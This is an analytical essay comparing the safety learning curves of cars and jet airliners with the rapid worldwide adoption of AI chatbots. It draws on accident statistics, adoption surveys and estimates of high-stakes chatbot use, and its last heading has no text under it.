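# Rapid global deployment of AI and the safety learning curves of earlier technologies

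## How did aviation and cars become safer with experience?

Technologies usually do more harm per use when they are new. Cars killed about twenty times as many Americans per mile driven in the early 1920s as they do now, and the rate of fatal crashes per flight in the first years of jet travel was several hundred times today's. A technology's safety learning curve is this fall in its rate of accidents or harm as people gain experience with it.

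People now often compare artificial intelligence with this curve. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins compares today's AI industry with the early years of flight, when flying was much less safe, and thinks AI companies could copy some of the habits that made it safer. Whether AI can become safer in the same way depends on four features of its deployment: AI products reach hundreds of millions of people within months, their providers change them centrally without users acting, they run as identical copies, and people can attack them on purpose.

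### Accidents per flight and per mile

Accident counts can mislead because they rise with use as well as with danger. Statisticians therefore divide them by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as the number of flights, miles driven or conversations with an AI.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) measures accident rates per departure, because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with flight-hours, aeroplanes in service or passenger-miles. Landing takes up only 1% of the time on a 1.5-hour flight but accounted for 35% of fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, while cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. A ten-hour flight and a one-hour flight each have one landing, so a rate per hour would make long-haul airlines look safer than they are. Cars meet hazards all along their route, and road agencies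 count deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles (one vehicle-mile is one vehicle driven one mile).

The trend in road safety also depends on whether deaths are counted per person or per mile. PBS, the American public broadcaster, points out that traffic killed almost exactly the same share of the US population in 1997 as in 1921, although deaths per vehicle-mile fell by 91% between 1925 and 1997. Each mile had become far safer, but Americans drove so many more miles that a person's yearly chance of dying on the road was almost unchanged. The rate per mile is the better measure of whether people learned to build and drive cars more safely, but it does not by itself give the total harm.

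### The two records

For roads, the longest series is FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration that runs to 2024. These are five of its years:

| Year | Vehicle-miles (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1946 | 341 | 31,874 | 9.35 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
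| 1999 | 2,690 | 41,717 | 1.55 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rate per mile driven fell by 95% over the whole period, halving about every 24 years on average. Until the early 1970s, though, driving grew faster than the rate fell, so the number of deaths quadrupled between 1921 and 1972 even as the rate dropped by more than 80%.

The earliest values in the FHWA table are uncertain because they must be later reconstructions. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated the miles driven for any year before 1923. The Council's own death rate, which uses deaths from national health statistics, fell 93% between 1923 and 2023, from 18.65 to 1.38. The FHWA rate fell 94% over the same period, from 21.02 to 1.26.

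It is harder to say how much of this fall counts as learning. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 article from the CDC, the US public health agency, credits a "successful public health response". But systematic federal work on vehicle safety began only in the 1960s, and by 1966 FHWA's rate had already fallen by two thirds from its 1925 level, or about 2.7% a year. From 1966 to 2010 it fell by about 3.6% a year, so the safety campaigns probably sped up a decline that was already under way. The magazine Governing attributes the 72% drop between 1966 and 1999 partly to better road design, seat belts and less drinking. The tougher drink-driving penalties that many states passed from the early 1980s are an example of learning from failure in the full sense. But Americans also drank 20% less per head in 1997 than in 1980, and that change mostly wasn't learning from failure.

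More driving experience does not guarantee progress. The US fatality rate was 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2010. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, after roughly another 47 trillion miles of driving. In between, the rate rose as high as 1.38. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than the year before but 7% more people died, in much the same cars and on the same roads. NHTSA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99, but rates are usually low in winter, and the rate for the first quarter of 2010 was 0.98.

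The airline curve is steeper, and it has kept falling. Boeing's data, as Werfelman reports in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, usually taken as the start of the Jet Age, and fewer than five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 for 2025. Boeing's list for that year gives the same rate, with three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures. The 1959 rate is based on very few flights (even in 1965 the world's jets made only 1.8 million, against 35.2 million in 2025), so a few crashes could change it greatly. Even measured from 1969, the rate has fallen around fifty-fold.

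The accident rate also depends on what is counted. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause had no official classification when they published. Including it would raise the 2025 rate to about 0.11. They also exclude hijacking, sabotage and military action, so their figures don't measure safety from deliberate attack. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts smaller turboprop aircraft. Its rate is higher than the manufacturers' but also fell, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

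### The learning loop

Each of these declines required people to carry out a repeating series of steps. Someone notices a failure, investigators diagnose the cause, engineers devise a repair, and the repair reaches every unit in service. Later designs, rules and training then incorporate the lesson. Higgins gives the example of pilots in the early decades, who sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and crashed on landing. After enough of these accidents, the industry installed warnings.

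The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft and the first jet airliner, went through the whole cycle of learning from experience. It began carrying paying passengers on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet belonging to the British airline BOAC broke up in the air near Elba soon after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board.

People notice an airliner crash immediately, but they can take much longer to recognise that the design is at fault. Detection delay is the time between a technology's first harm and the recognition that the technology caused it. A Comet airliner broke up near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people, and the inquiry blamed a storm. It remains uncertain whether that aircraft had the fault later found in other Comets. If it did, the detection delay had already lasted eight months when another Comet crashed off Elba.

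BOAC stopped its Comet flights after Elba, and a committee that reviewed the possible causes mistakenly judged fire the most likely. Engineers fitted protections against fire, and the Comets went back into service on 23 March 1954. Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a second Comet from Rome broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

This time the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate. The Royal Navy was already raising wreckage from the seabed off Elba, and the government's aircraft research establishment at Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate repeated cabin pressurisation. In June the cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including about 1,200 real ones. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow slowly under repeated loading. The cracks started at the corners of openings in the cabin's skin.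 The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost off Naples had made 900.

Before the Comet entered service, De Havilland tested a section of its cabin, which survived many thousands of pressure cycles. But the engineers had first loaded that section well beyond its working pressure, and investigators later concluded that this had strengthened the metal at the points where cracks would otherwise have begun. The test therefore gave a reassuring result that did not apply to the aircraft the company was selling.

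A public inquiry under Lord Cohen sat in the autumn of 1954 and reported in February 1955. The early Comets never returned to airline service. A new version, the Comet 4, had a thicker skin and reshaped openings, and BOAC used it to open the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, nearly five years after the crash off Elba. Airbus' accident statistics start in 1958 because regular transatlantic jet flights began that year. The inquiry was public, so rival manufacturers could read its findings, and full-scale fatigue tests of the cabin became normal practice for later airliners.

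Later rounds of the loop addressed human and organizational causes. Airbus describes an early period of technical fixes, then a turn in the 1970s to human error, which led to Crew Resource Management, which trains flight crews to share information and divide their work. In the 1990s the industry also began to address how airlines manage risk. The lessons therefore shaped training manuals and company procedures as well as aircraft. Each generation of jets has also had a lower accident rate than the one before.

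### Too little use, or too slow a response

The loop can be slow because there is too little exposure to bring a fault to light, or because people take a long time to notice, diagnose and repair it. A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose a fault strikes with probability $p$ on each use, and people use the product $N$ times a day. The first failure then arrives after about $1/(pN)$ days on average. If noticing it, finding the cause and repairing every unit takes a further $D$ days, the time needed for one lesson is

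$$T = \frac{1}{pN} + D$$

If a fault occurs once in a million uses and the response takes $D = 100$ days, then at 10,000 uses a day the first failure comes after about 100 days and learning from it takes about 200 days in total. On average, one more failure happens during the response. At 10 million uses a day, the first failure comes within about two and a half hours, but the response still takes 100 days, during which the fault affects about 1,000 more people. Mass use nearly eliminates the wait for the first failure, but it doesn't shorten $D$, and it raises the harm done in that time a thousandfold.

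Mass use also helps people notice some problems sooner, because a thousand similar complaints form a pattern that one complaint doesn't, but only if somebody connects the complaints with the product. Mass use would have helped little with the Comet, partly because fatigue cracks grow with the number of flights a single aircraft has made. Ten times as many Comets, flown at the same pace, would have put ten times as many passengers at risk without making the first crack appear much sooner. The water tank tests helped because they simulated years of flights in weeks with nobody on board.

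Airline accidents are now too rare to learn much from. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ flights is about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a new airliner is at least as safe as today's average of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, its makers would need about 33 million flights without a fatal accident, roughly the number of jet departures worldwide in 2025. Willie Walsh, the head of IATA, says a single accident among that year's nearly 40 million flights now affects the global data, and Airbus uses ten-year averages for the same reason.

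The industry has responded by learning from flights that ended safely. Analysts, many of them working through joint airline-regulator bodies, search recordings from ordinary flights for approaches that were too fast or badly lined up with the runway. Risky approaches are far more common than crashes, so the same amount of flying yields many more lessons.

Investigators can still be slow to find the cause of a crash. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that late accident investigations are holding back safety improvements. When Boeing published its figures in April 2026, the Air India crash still had no official cause, about ten months and 27 million departures after it happened.

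## How fast has AI spread compared with earlier technologies?

How much people use a product affects how soon a fault appears and how much harm it does before anyone fixes it. Use of cars and jets grew over decades, while AI chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users within two or three years. The measured speed of AI's spread depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through a society.

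### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced a million users five days later. Since 2023 it has stated how many people use ChatGPT each week. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, collected the figures:

| Date | Weekly users (millions) |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 |
| August 2024 | 200 |
| February 2025 | 400 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
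| February 2026 | over 900 |
| August 2026 | over 1,000 |
| September–October 2026 | 1,200 |
| December 2026 | over 1,200 |

The count rose twelvefold in about 34 months, doubling every nine and a half months on average. The first three doublings took nine, six and eight months. The fourth, to 1.6 billion, still hadn't happened fourteen months after OpenAI announced 800 million. Growth had to slow eventually, since 1.2 billion is already about one in seven people alive.

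Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that growth was speeding up again, with 200 million more weekly users in 60 days. The Free Press Journal notes that this claim is OpenAI's own. OpenAI first reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September and still reported "over 1.2 billion" in December, so either growth slowed or the company was repeating a round number.

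Google's Gemini has grown at a similar pace. It had 90 million monthly users in October 2024, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users* (2025), and 950 million in July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). SentiSense's *Google Gemini Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive announced on 11 August that Gemini had reached one billion.

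A monthly count includes people who open an app only once in a month, so it gives a higher figure than a weekly count like OpenAI's. Companies also count in different ways. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares their claims with estimates from Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. For May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, which is consistent with OpenAI's weekly figures, and that Gemini had 662 million, when Google was claiming 900 million.

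### Cars, jets and social networks

Driving in America doubled about every nine and a half years between 1921 and 1946, according to the Federal Highway Administration, and jet flights doubled about every 14 years between 1965 and 2025. ChatGPT's users doubled about every nine and a half months. The driving and flight figures measure use, which can grow faster or slower than the number of users. They also begin some years after cars and jets went on sale, so they may miss the fastest growth. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the twelvefold difference between driving and ChatGPT.

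Social networks come much closer. The News in Data counted the months each product took to reach a billion users:

| Product | Months from launch to a billion users |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (weekly users) | 44 |
| TikTok | 49 |
| Instagram | 92 |
| Facebook | 103 |

Measured from launch, ChatGPT had fewer users than TikTok for about two and a half years before overtaking it. TikTok's count includes users of Musical.ly, an app it absorbed in 2018, and Facebook's count starts in February 2004, when only Harvard students could join. ChatGPT leads the fastest social network by months, compared with decades for cars and aircraft.

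### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Comin and Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average.

Their method relies on the fact that curves of a technology's use over time have much the same shape in different countries. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates this with landline phone calls, measured relative to the size of the economy, in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six curves look like one curve shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to arrive. The vertical shift shows how intensively a country uses the technology, as Comin and Mestieri (2022) explain in *If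 Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*.

A lag of 45 years means that a technology arrived in a country 45 years after its invention, not that it took 45 years to reach, say, 40% of the population. If ChatGPT's launch counts as the invention, its lag was close to zero wherever people could open the website that day. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags were already shorter for newer technologies than for older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the estimates to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years and the same decline. AI's quick arrival therefore continues a long trend.

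Based on the vertical shifts in the same working paper, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively (53%) as advanced ones, even after the technologies had arrived.

### The American survey

The most careful comparison with personal computers is in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. The three economists added questions about it to their Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and combined the August and November 2024 waves, which had about 10,000 respondents in all.

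In 1984 the US government's monthly labour survey began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. The economists copied the wording, asking, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They asked separately about use outside work. They could then compare AI and PC use at the same number of years after each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be ChatGPT in 2022 and the IBM PC in 1981. For the internet they counted from 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic.

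The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who signed up to take surveys and may be keener on technology than most. The economists weighted the answers to match the population and checked them against other surveys. One, from the Pew Research Center, sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the economists' survey later that year. The similar results are reassuring, but this is a loose check because the surveys were taken at different times.

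Nearly 40% of survey respondents used generative AI in late 2024. It took two years to reach that share, compared with about five for the internet and about twelve for PCs, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

Almost all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34% of people used generative AI two years after launch and 5% used a PC three years after launch. Use at work was similar after the same periods, at 27% for AI and 25% for PCs. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and using that year as the PC's launch date would make its adoption look even slower.

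The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows 61.8% of adults under 65 using generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* still listed that wave as the latest in November 2026. The economists first published a figure of 39.4% for August 2024, but FRED now gives 44.6%, so comparing the original figure with the current series overstates growth since then by about five percentage points.

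That growth is much slower than ChatGPT's. The share of American adults using AI rose by less than two fifths in about 21 months, while ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide more than quadrupled. ChatGPT gained some 700 million of them in that time, about twice the US population, so most must live outside the country.

### Counting people and counting hours

Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month and a programmer who works with one all day both count as users. In the survey, workers therefore also report how many days in the past week they used AI for their job, and for how long on those days.

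The answers come in broad bands, so the economists calculate a lowest and a highest possible value. For example, a worker with a 40-hour, five-day week might report using AI on more than one day but not every day, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each of those days. That means at least two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of the week's hours, and at most four days of an hour, or 10%. Across all workers, including those who never used AI, the range was 1.3% to 5.4% of American work hours in November 2024. By 2025 it was 2.0% to 8.1%, according to *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025).

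FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* give one estimate for each measure. The first estimates below date from the third quarter of 2024 or soon after.

| Measure (US workers aged 18–64) | First reading | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
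| Share of work hours in which AI helps | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Nearly half of American workers use AI for their jobs, but it helps in only about one work hour in sixteen. Estimates of the time saved are rougher, because they rely on people's guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The share of work hours spent using AI rose by 54%, against 39% for weekly users, so the average weekly user now spends more time with AI than before. Even so, that share is doubling only about every two and a half to three years, several times more slowly than ChatGPT's user count has, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different populations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey's authors, reports that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of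 their tasks, which suggests that hours will keep rising after most people have tried it.

The two measures also grow differently over time. The number of users usually follows an S-shaped curve, because growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt the technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow this curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them. Use can keep growing after adoption levels off, for example when people who already have telephones make more calls.

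Even counts of people depend on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Half of US employees told the pollster Gallup in February 2026 that they used AI at work at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 30% of people who use AI at work hadn't done so in the previous week. One of the surveys that Stanford tracks shows use at work falling.

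For safety, hours of use matter more than the number of users because they measure exposure more closely. They also weaken the claim that AI has outpaced the PC. The 1984 survey didn't record how long people used their computers, so the two technologies can't be compared in hours, but many early PC users were secretaries, who may well have spent most of the day at the keyboard.

### Why AI spread so quickly

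Most people already had what they needed to use a chatbot. By 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Early motorists had to buy a car and wait for paved roads, telephone companies had to run a wire to each home, and air travel needed airports. The first home PC users had to buy a computer, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription.

ChatGPT is also free to try. OpenAI has just over 100 million paying customers, including businesses, so roughly eleven in twelve of its weekly users pay nothing. Bick and colleagues think low cost and ease of use are a likely reason for AI's faster spread outside work. Their figures for work fit this explanation. Employers generally paid for office computers in 1984, so the PC was also free to workers, and it spread at work about as fast as AI has.

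The third cause is central hosting, which means the model runs on the provider's computers. A carmaker has to build another car for each new driver, but OpenAI can add a user without making or delivering anything. However, every answer uses computing power that the provider must pay for, a running cost that carmakers and PC makers never had, so the provider's supply of computing power can limit growth.

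Comparing social networks helps to separate these causes. Facebook was free and centrally hosted from the start, but it launched three years before the first iPhone and took 103 months to reach a billion users. TikTok, also free and centrally hosted, launched internationally in 2017, when billions of people carried smartphones, and took 49 months. Most of the difference probably comes from the phones and networks already in place. Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to its existing apps WhatsApp and Instagram, and by the company's own count the assistant had a billion monthly users in 20 months.

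## Do large user numbers mean that AI is doing high-stakes work?

The number of people who use AI and the hours they spend on it do not show how much of that use is high-stakes, meaning that an error could cause death, injury, large loss or the denial of something important. Most of the danger comes from high-stakes use. If a billion people used a chatbot every week but asked it only for recipes and birthday messages, there would be hardly any risk.

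In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly wherever errors can do serious harm. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. If they are right, most of AI's rapid growth is in uses where mistakes do little harm, and people will have years to learn from failures in higher-stakes uses.

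### Why costly errors slow a technology down

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, which underlies ChatGPT. Innovation turns the method into products, and adoption and diffusion follow. A laboratory may improve its models within months, but a hospital has to test them, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using them.

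Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 ways organizations use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then make a decision about that person. Some systems, for example, estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime or that a parent will mistreat a child. Most of the systems still ran on decades-old statistical techniques, with a few input variables chosen by hand. None used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this lag, because developers struggle to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

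One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built by Epic, a company that sells medical-records software to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the test data this input partly revealed which patients had it. In hospitals, the tool had to warn doctors before they recognized sepsis, when they would not yet have prescribed antibiotics for it.

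The Epic case supports their argument less well than the survey does. Hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness came to light, so whatever checks it had passed had not kept it out of use. The case is better evidence that high-stakes uses of AI need to spread slowly than that they actually do. Hospitals do record which patients develop sepsis, though, so it was possible to compare the tool's alerts with what happened and count the cases it missed.

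Self-driving cars are a clearer example of safety limiting how fast a technology develops. Their developers put cars on the road, collect data, improve the software and then try harder conditions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Self-driving cars have needed more than two decades, because developers could make each round of road testing only somewhat larger than the last without endangering people.

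### Firms and clinics

Evidence on formal use in firms and clinics mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In formal use, an organization decides to use a tool and often needs approval from a committee or regulator first.

Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, most American firms still reported no recent use of AI. Between 17% and 20% had used it in the previous two weeks when surveyed between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

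Even this overstates the recent growth. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", which also covers office work, so some of the jump from 10% to 17% must come from the new question.

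Firms don't expect a surge either. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms in the survey expected to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June matched that forecast. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms now expect use to reach about 22% by autumn 2026.

The same researchers also examined how firms use AI. Of the firms that use it, 52% use it for sales and marketing, where mistakes seldom injure anyone. Production and distribution are among the functions where they use it least. The most common task for workers is writing or editing, which 85% of firms using generative AI report. Because few firms use AI at all, only about 9% of all American firms use it for marketing. About one in ten of the businesses that the bureau approached replied, so the estimates are reliable only if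 those businesses are typical.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of doctors reported using AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38% a year before. The share using it for notes and billing codes rose from 13% to 21%, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. Use grew quickly for paperwork but barely for diagnosis, where an error does more harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The survey is two years old, though, and use in diagnosis may well have grown since.

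### What people ask chatbots

People also use chatbots informally for high-stakes decisions. Someone asks about a dose of medicine, an eviction notice or a debt and acts on the answer, and nobody approves or records it. This informal use is much harder to measure.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI, is the most detailed account of what ChatGPT users ask. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts and used a language model to classify one message from each, so that no researcher read the messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, had ChatGPT produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

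The classification is based on topic, not on what could go wrong. A question about moisturiser and one about chest pain both fall under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care". A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller might be placed in the category for specific facts, alongside questions about football results.

The volume of possibly dangerous questions is easiest to see in health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, more than a quarter of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Over 5% of messages are about health, which would be at least 130 million a day at the mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion daily messages.

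OpenAI also reports that seven in ten of these conversations in the US happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, those hours make up 27% of the week, so about the same share would fall outside them if people asked at random times. Still, most of the people asking could not have phoned their doctor's office at that moment.

A poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 32% of American adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 29% had done so about their physical health. About 42% of those who asked about physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. That is about 12% of American adults, or some 32 million people. Many of them probably asked about something minor and didn't need to see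 a doctor.

A West Health and Gallup survey (West Health, 2026) found that more than half of Americans who had recently used AI for health did so before or after seeing a doctor. PBS notes that about eight in ten adults sought health information from a professional in the past year, while three in ten sought it from AI. Chatbots have not displaced doctors, but millions of people have relied on a chatbot alone for advice on a particular question.

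Data from Claude, a rival chatbot, suggest that high-stakes use is common outside health too. Anthropic, which makes Claude, let outside researchers analyse its conversations, and a Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of them. The group's definition of consequential, work that affects others or is hard to undo, is broad enough to include an email to a client. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports a finer breakdown of only those conversations containing a task that someone could act on. The researchers rated 56% of these as consequential or worse and 12% as high-stakes. For legal and financial guidance, nearly a quarter were high-stakes.

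The 12% figure comes closest to measuring high-stakes use, but it can't be applied directly to ChatGPT because Claude's users lean towards professional work. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. In another sample, from Anthropic's researchers, about 38,000 of 639,000 Claude users (6%) asked what they should do in their personal lives. Some of their questions were about medication doses and infant care, as the University of Michigan points out, and some people told Claude that they could not afford professional help.

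### Why informal use escapes the speed limits

The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply to organizations. A developer has to build and test an application for a particular purpose, a regulator may have to clear it, and a hospital or bank has to buy it and integrate it into its work. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to refuse.

A general chatbot lets people skip all of these steps. Nobody has to develop a product for checking drug interactions, because a user creates that application by typing the question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe progress in computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a machine to do a new task. For someone with a health question, that effort is now one sentence, and innovation and adoption happen together in a few seconds.

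*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. That distinction doesn't remove the safety benefit, since slow institutions still limit how many people a faulty tool can hurt. But it does identify a weakness, because institutions can't slow use that bypasses them.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that reported using AI in late 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Much of the gap arises because large firms are more likely to use AI. Weighted by employment, the firms' share rises to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Even if every employee of those firms used AI, about nine workers in every hundred would be using it for employers that report none. This estimate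 is rough because the two surveys cover different people and periods, but it suggests that some employees use chatbots without their employer's knowledge.

Product labels don't show whether AI is doing high-stakes work either. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions that can draw on a user's own records, as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". American regulators judge medical devices largely by the use that the maker intends, so the wording matters. Yet OpenAI's healthcare report includes the case of a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The woman entered her mother's symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. ChatGPT helped in this case, but it was doing the work of a triage nurse, and a wrong answer could have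 given false reassurance.

Programming agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, make it harder to separate formal from informal use. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that agents' mistakes would be serious enough to slow their spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that some companies now write hardly any code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has written about 90% of its own code. An agent with access to a live system can delete a customer database or introduce a security hole. Software firms have no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, so a team can give an agent that access the day it decides to. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), ChatGPT's users are more than twice as likely to have it carry out a task at work as outside work, and a person who delegates a task has fewer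 chances to catch an error than one who asks for advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that society can regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. Their precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor might add that people have long taken medical advice from search engines and social media, so only the extra harm should count against chatbots. The polls partly support this, since 64% of people who get health advice from social media say they often don't follow it up, compared with the 42% of AI users who never did.

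The comparison with older sources of advice is fair and could shrink the estimated harm a good deal. But the Flash Crash is a poor precedent, because exchanges record every trade and the whole market watched prices fall. If someone takes the wrong dose at home after asking a chatbot, the hospital sees an overdose and may never learn of the conversation. Regulators can't respond to a new high-stakes use until somebody notices it.

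### One billion users, very different harm

Some arithmetic shows how little the number of users determines. All the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose a billion people each have five conversations a week with a chatbot. A share $s$ of the conversations is high-stakes, and a fraction $e$ of those contains a serious error. Most errors do no damage because the person spots them, asks someone else or does nothing, so suppose that one in a hundred leads to serious harm. The number of people seriously harmed each week is then

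$$H = 5 \times 10^9 \times s \times e \times 0.01$$

The 12% in the table comes from the Claude data, and the other values are round guesses.

| Share of conversations that are high-stakes | Serious errors in those conversations | Serious errors a week | People seriously harmed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 12% | 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 600 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
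| 12% | 1 in 100 | 6,000,000 | 60,000 |

The outcomes differ by a factor of 1,200 even though the users and the number of conversations are the same. Nobody outside the companies can tell which row is most accurate.

Developers can lower the error rate quickly. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that the share of ChatGPT's health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Deaths per mile on American roads took decades to fall that far. But OpenAI's figure measures flagged answers rather than injuries, and OpenAI did the counting itself and has not published the results for outside review.

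A change in how people use a chatbot can cancel such a gain. If the high-stakes share of use rose from 1% to 12% while the error rate fell by 71%, harm would still be about three and a half times higher. There are already some signs of heavier use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

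### The missing denominator

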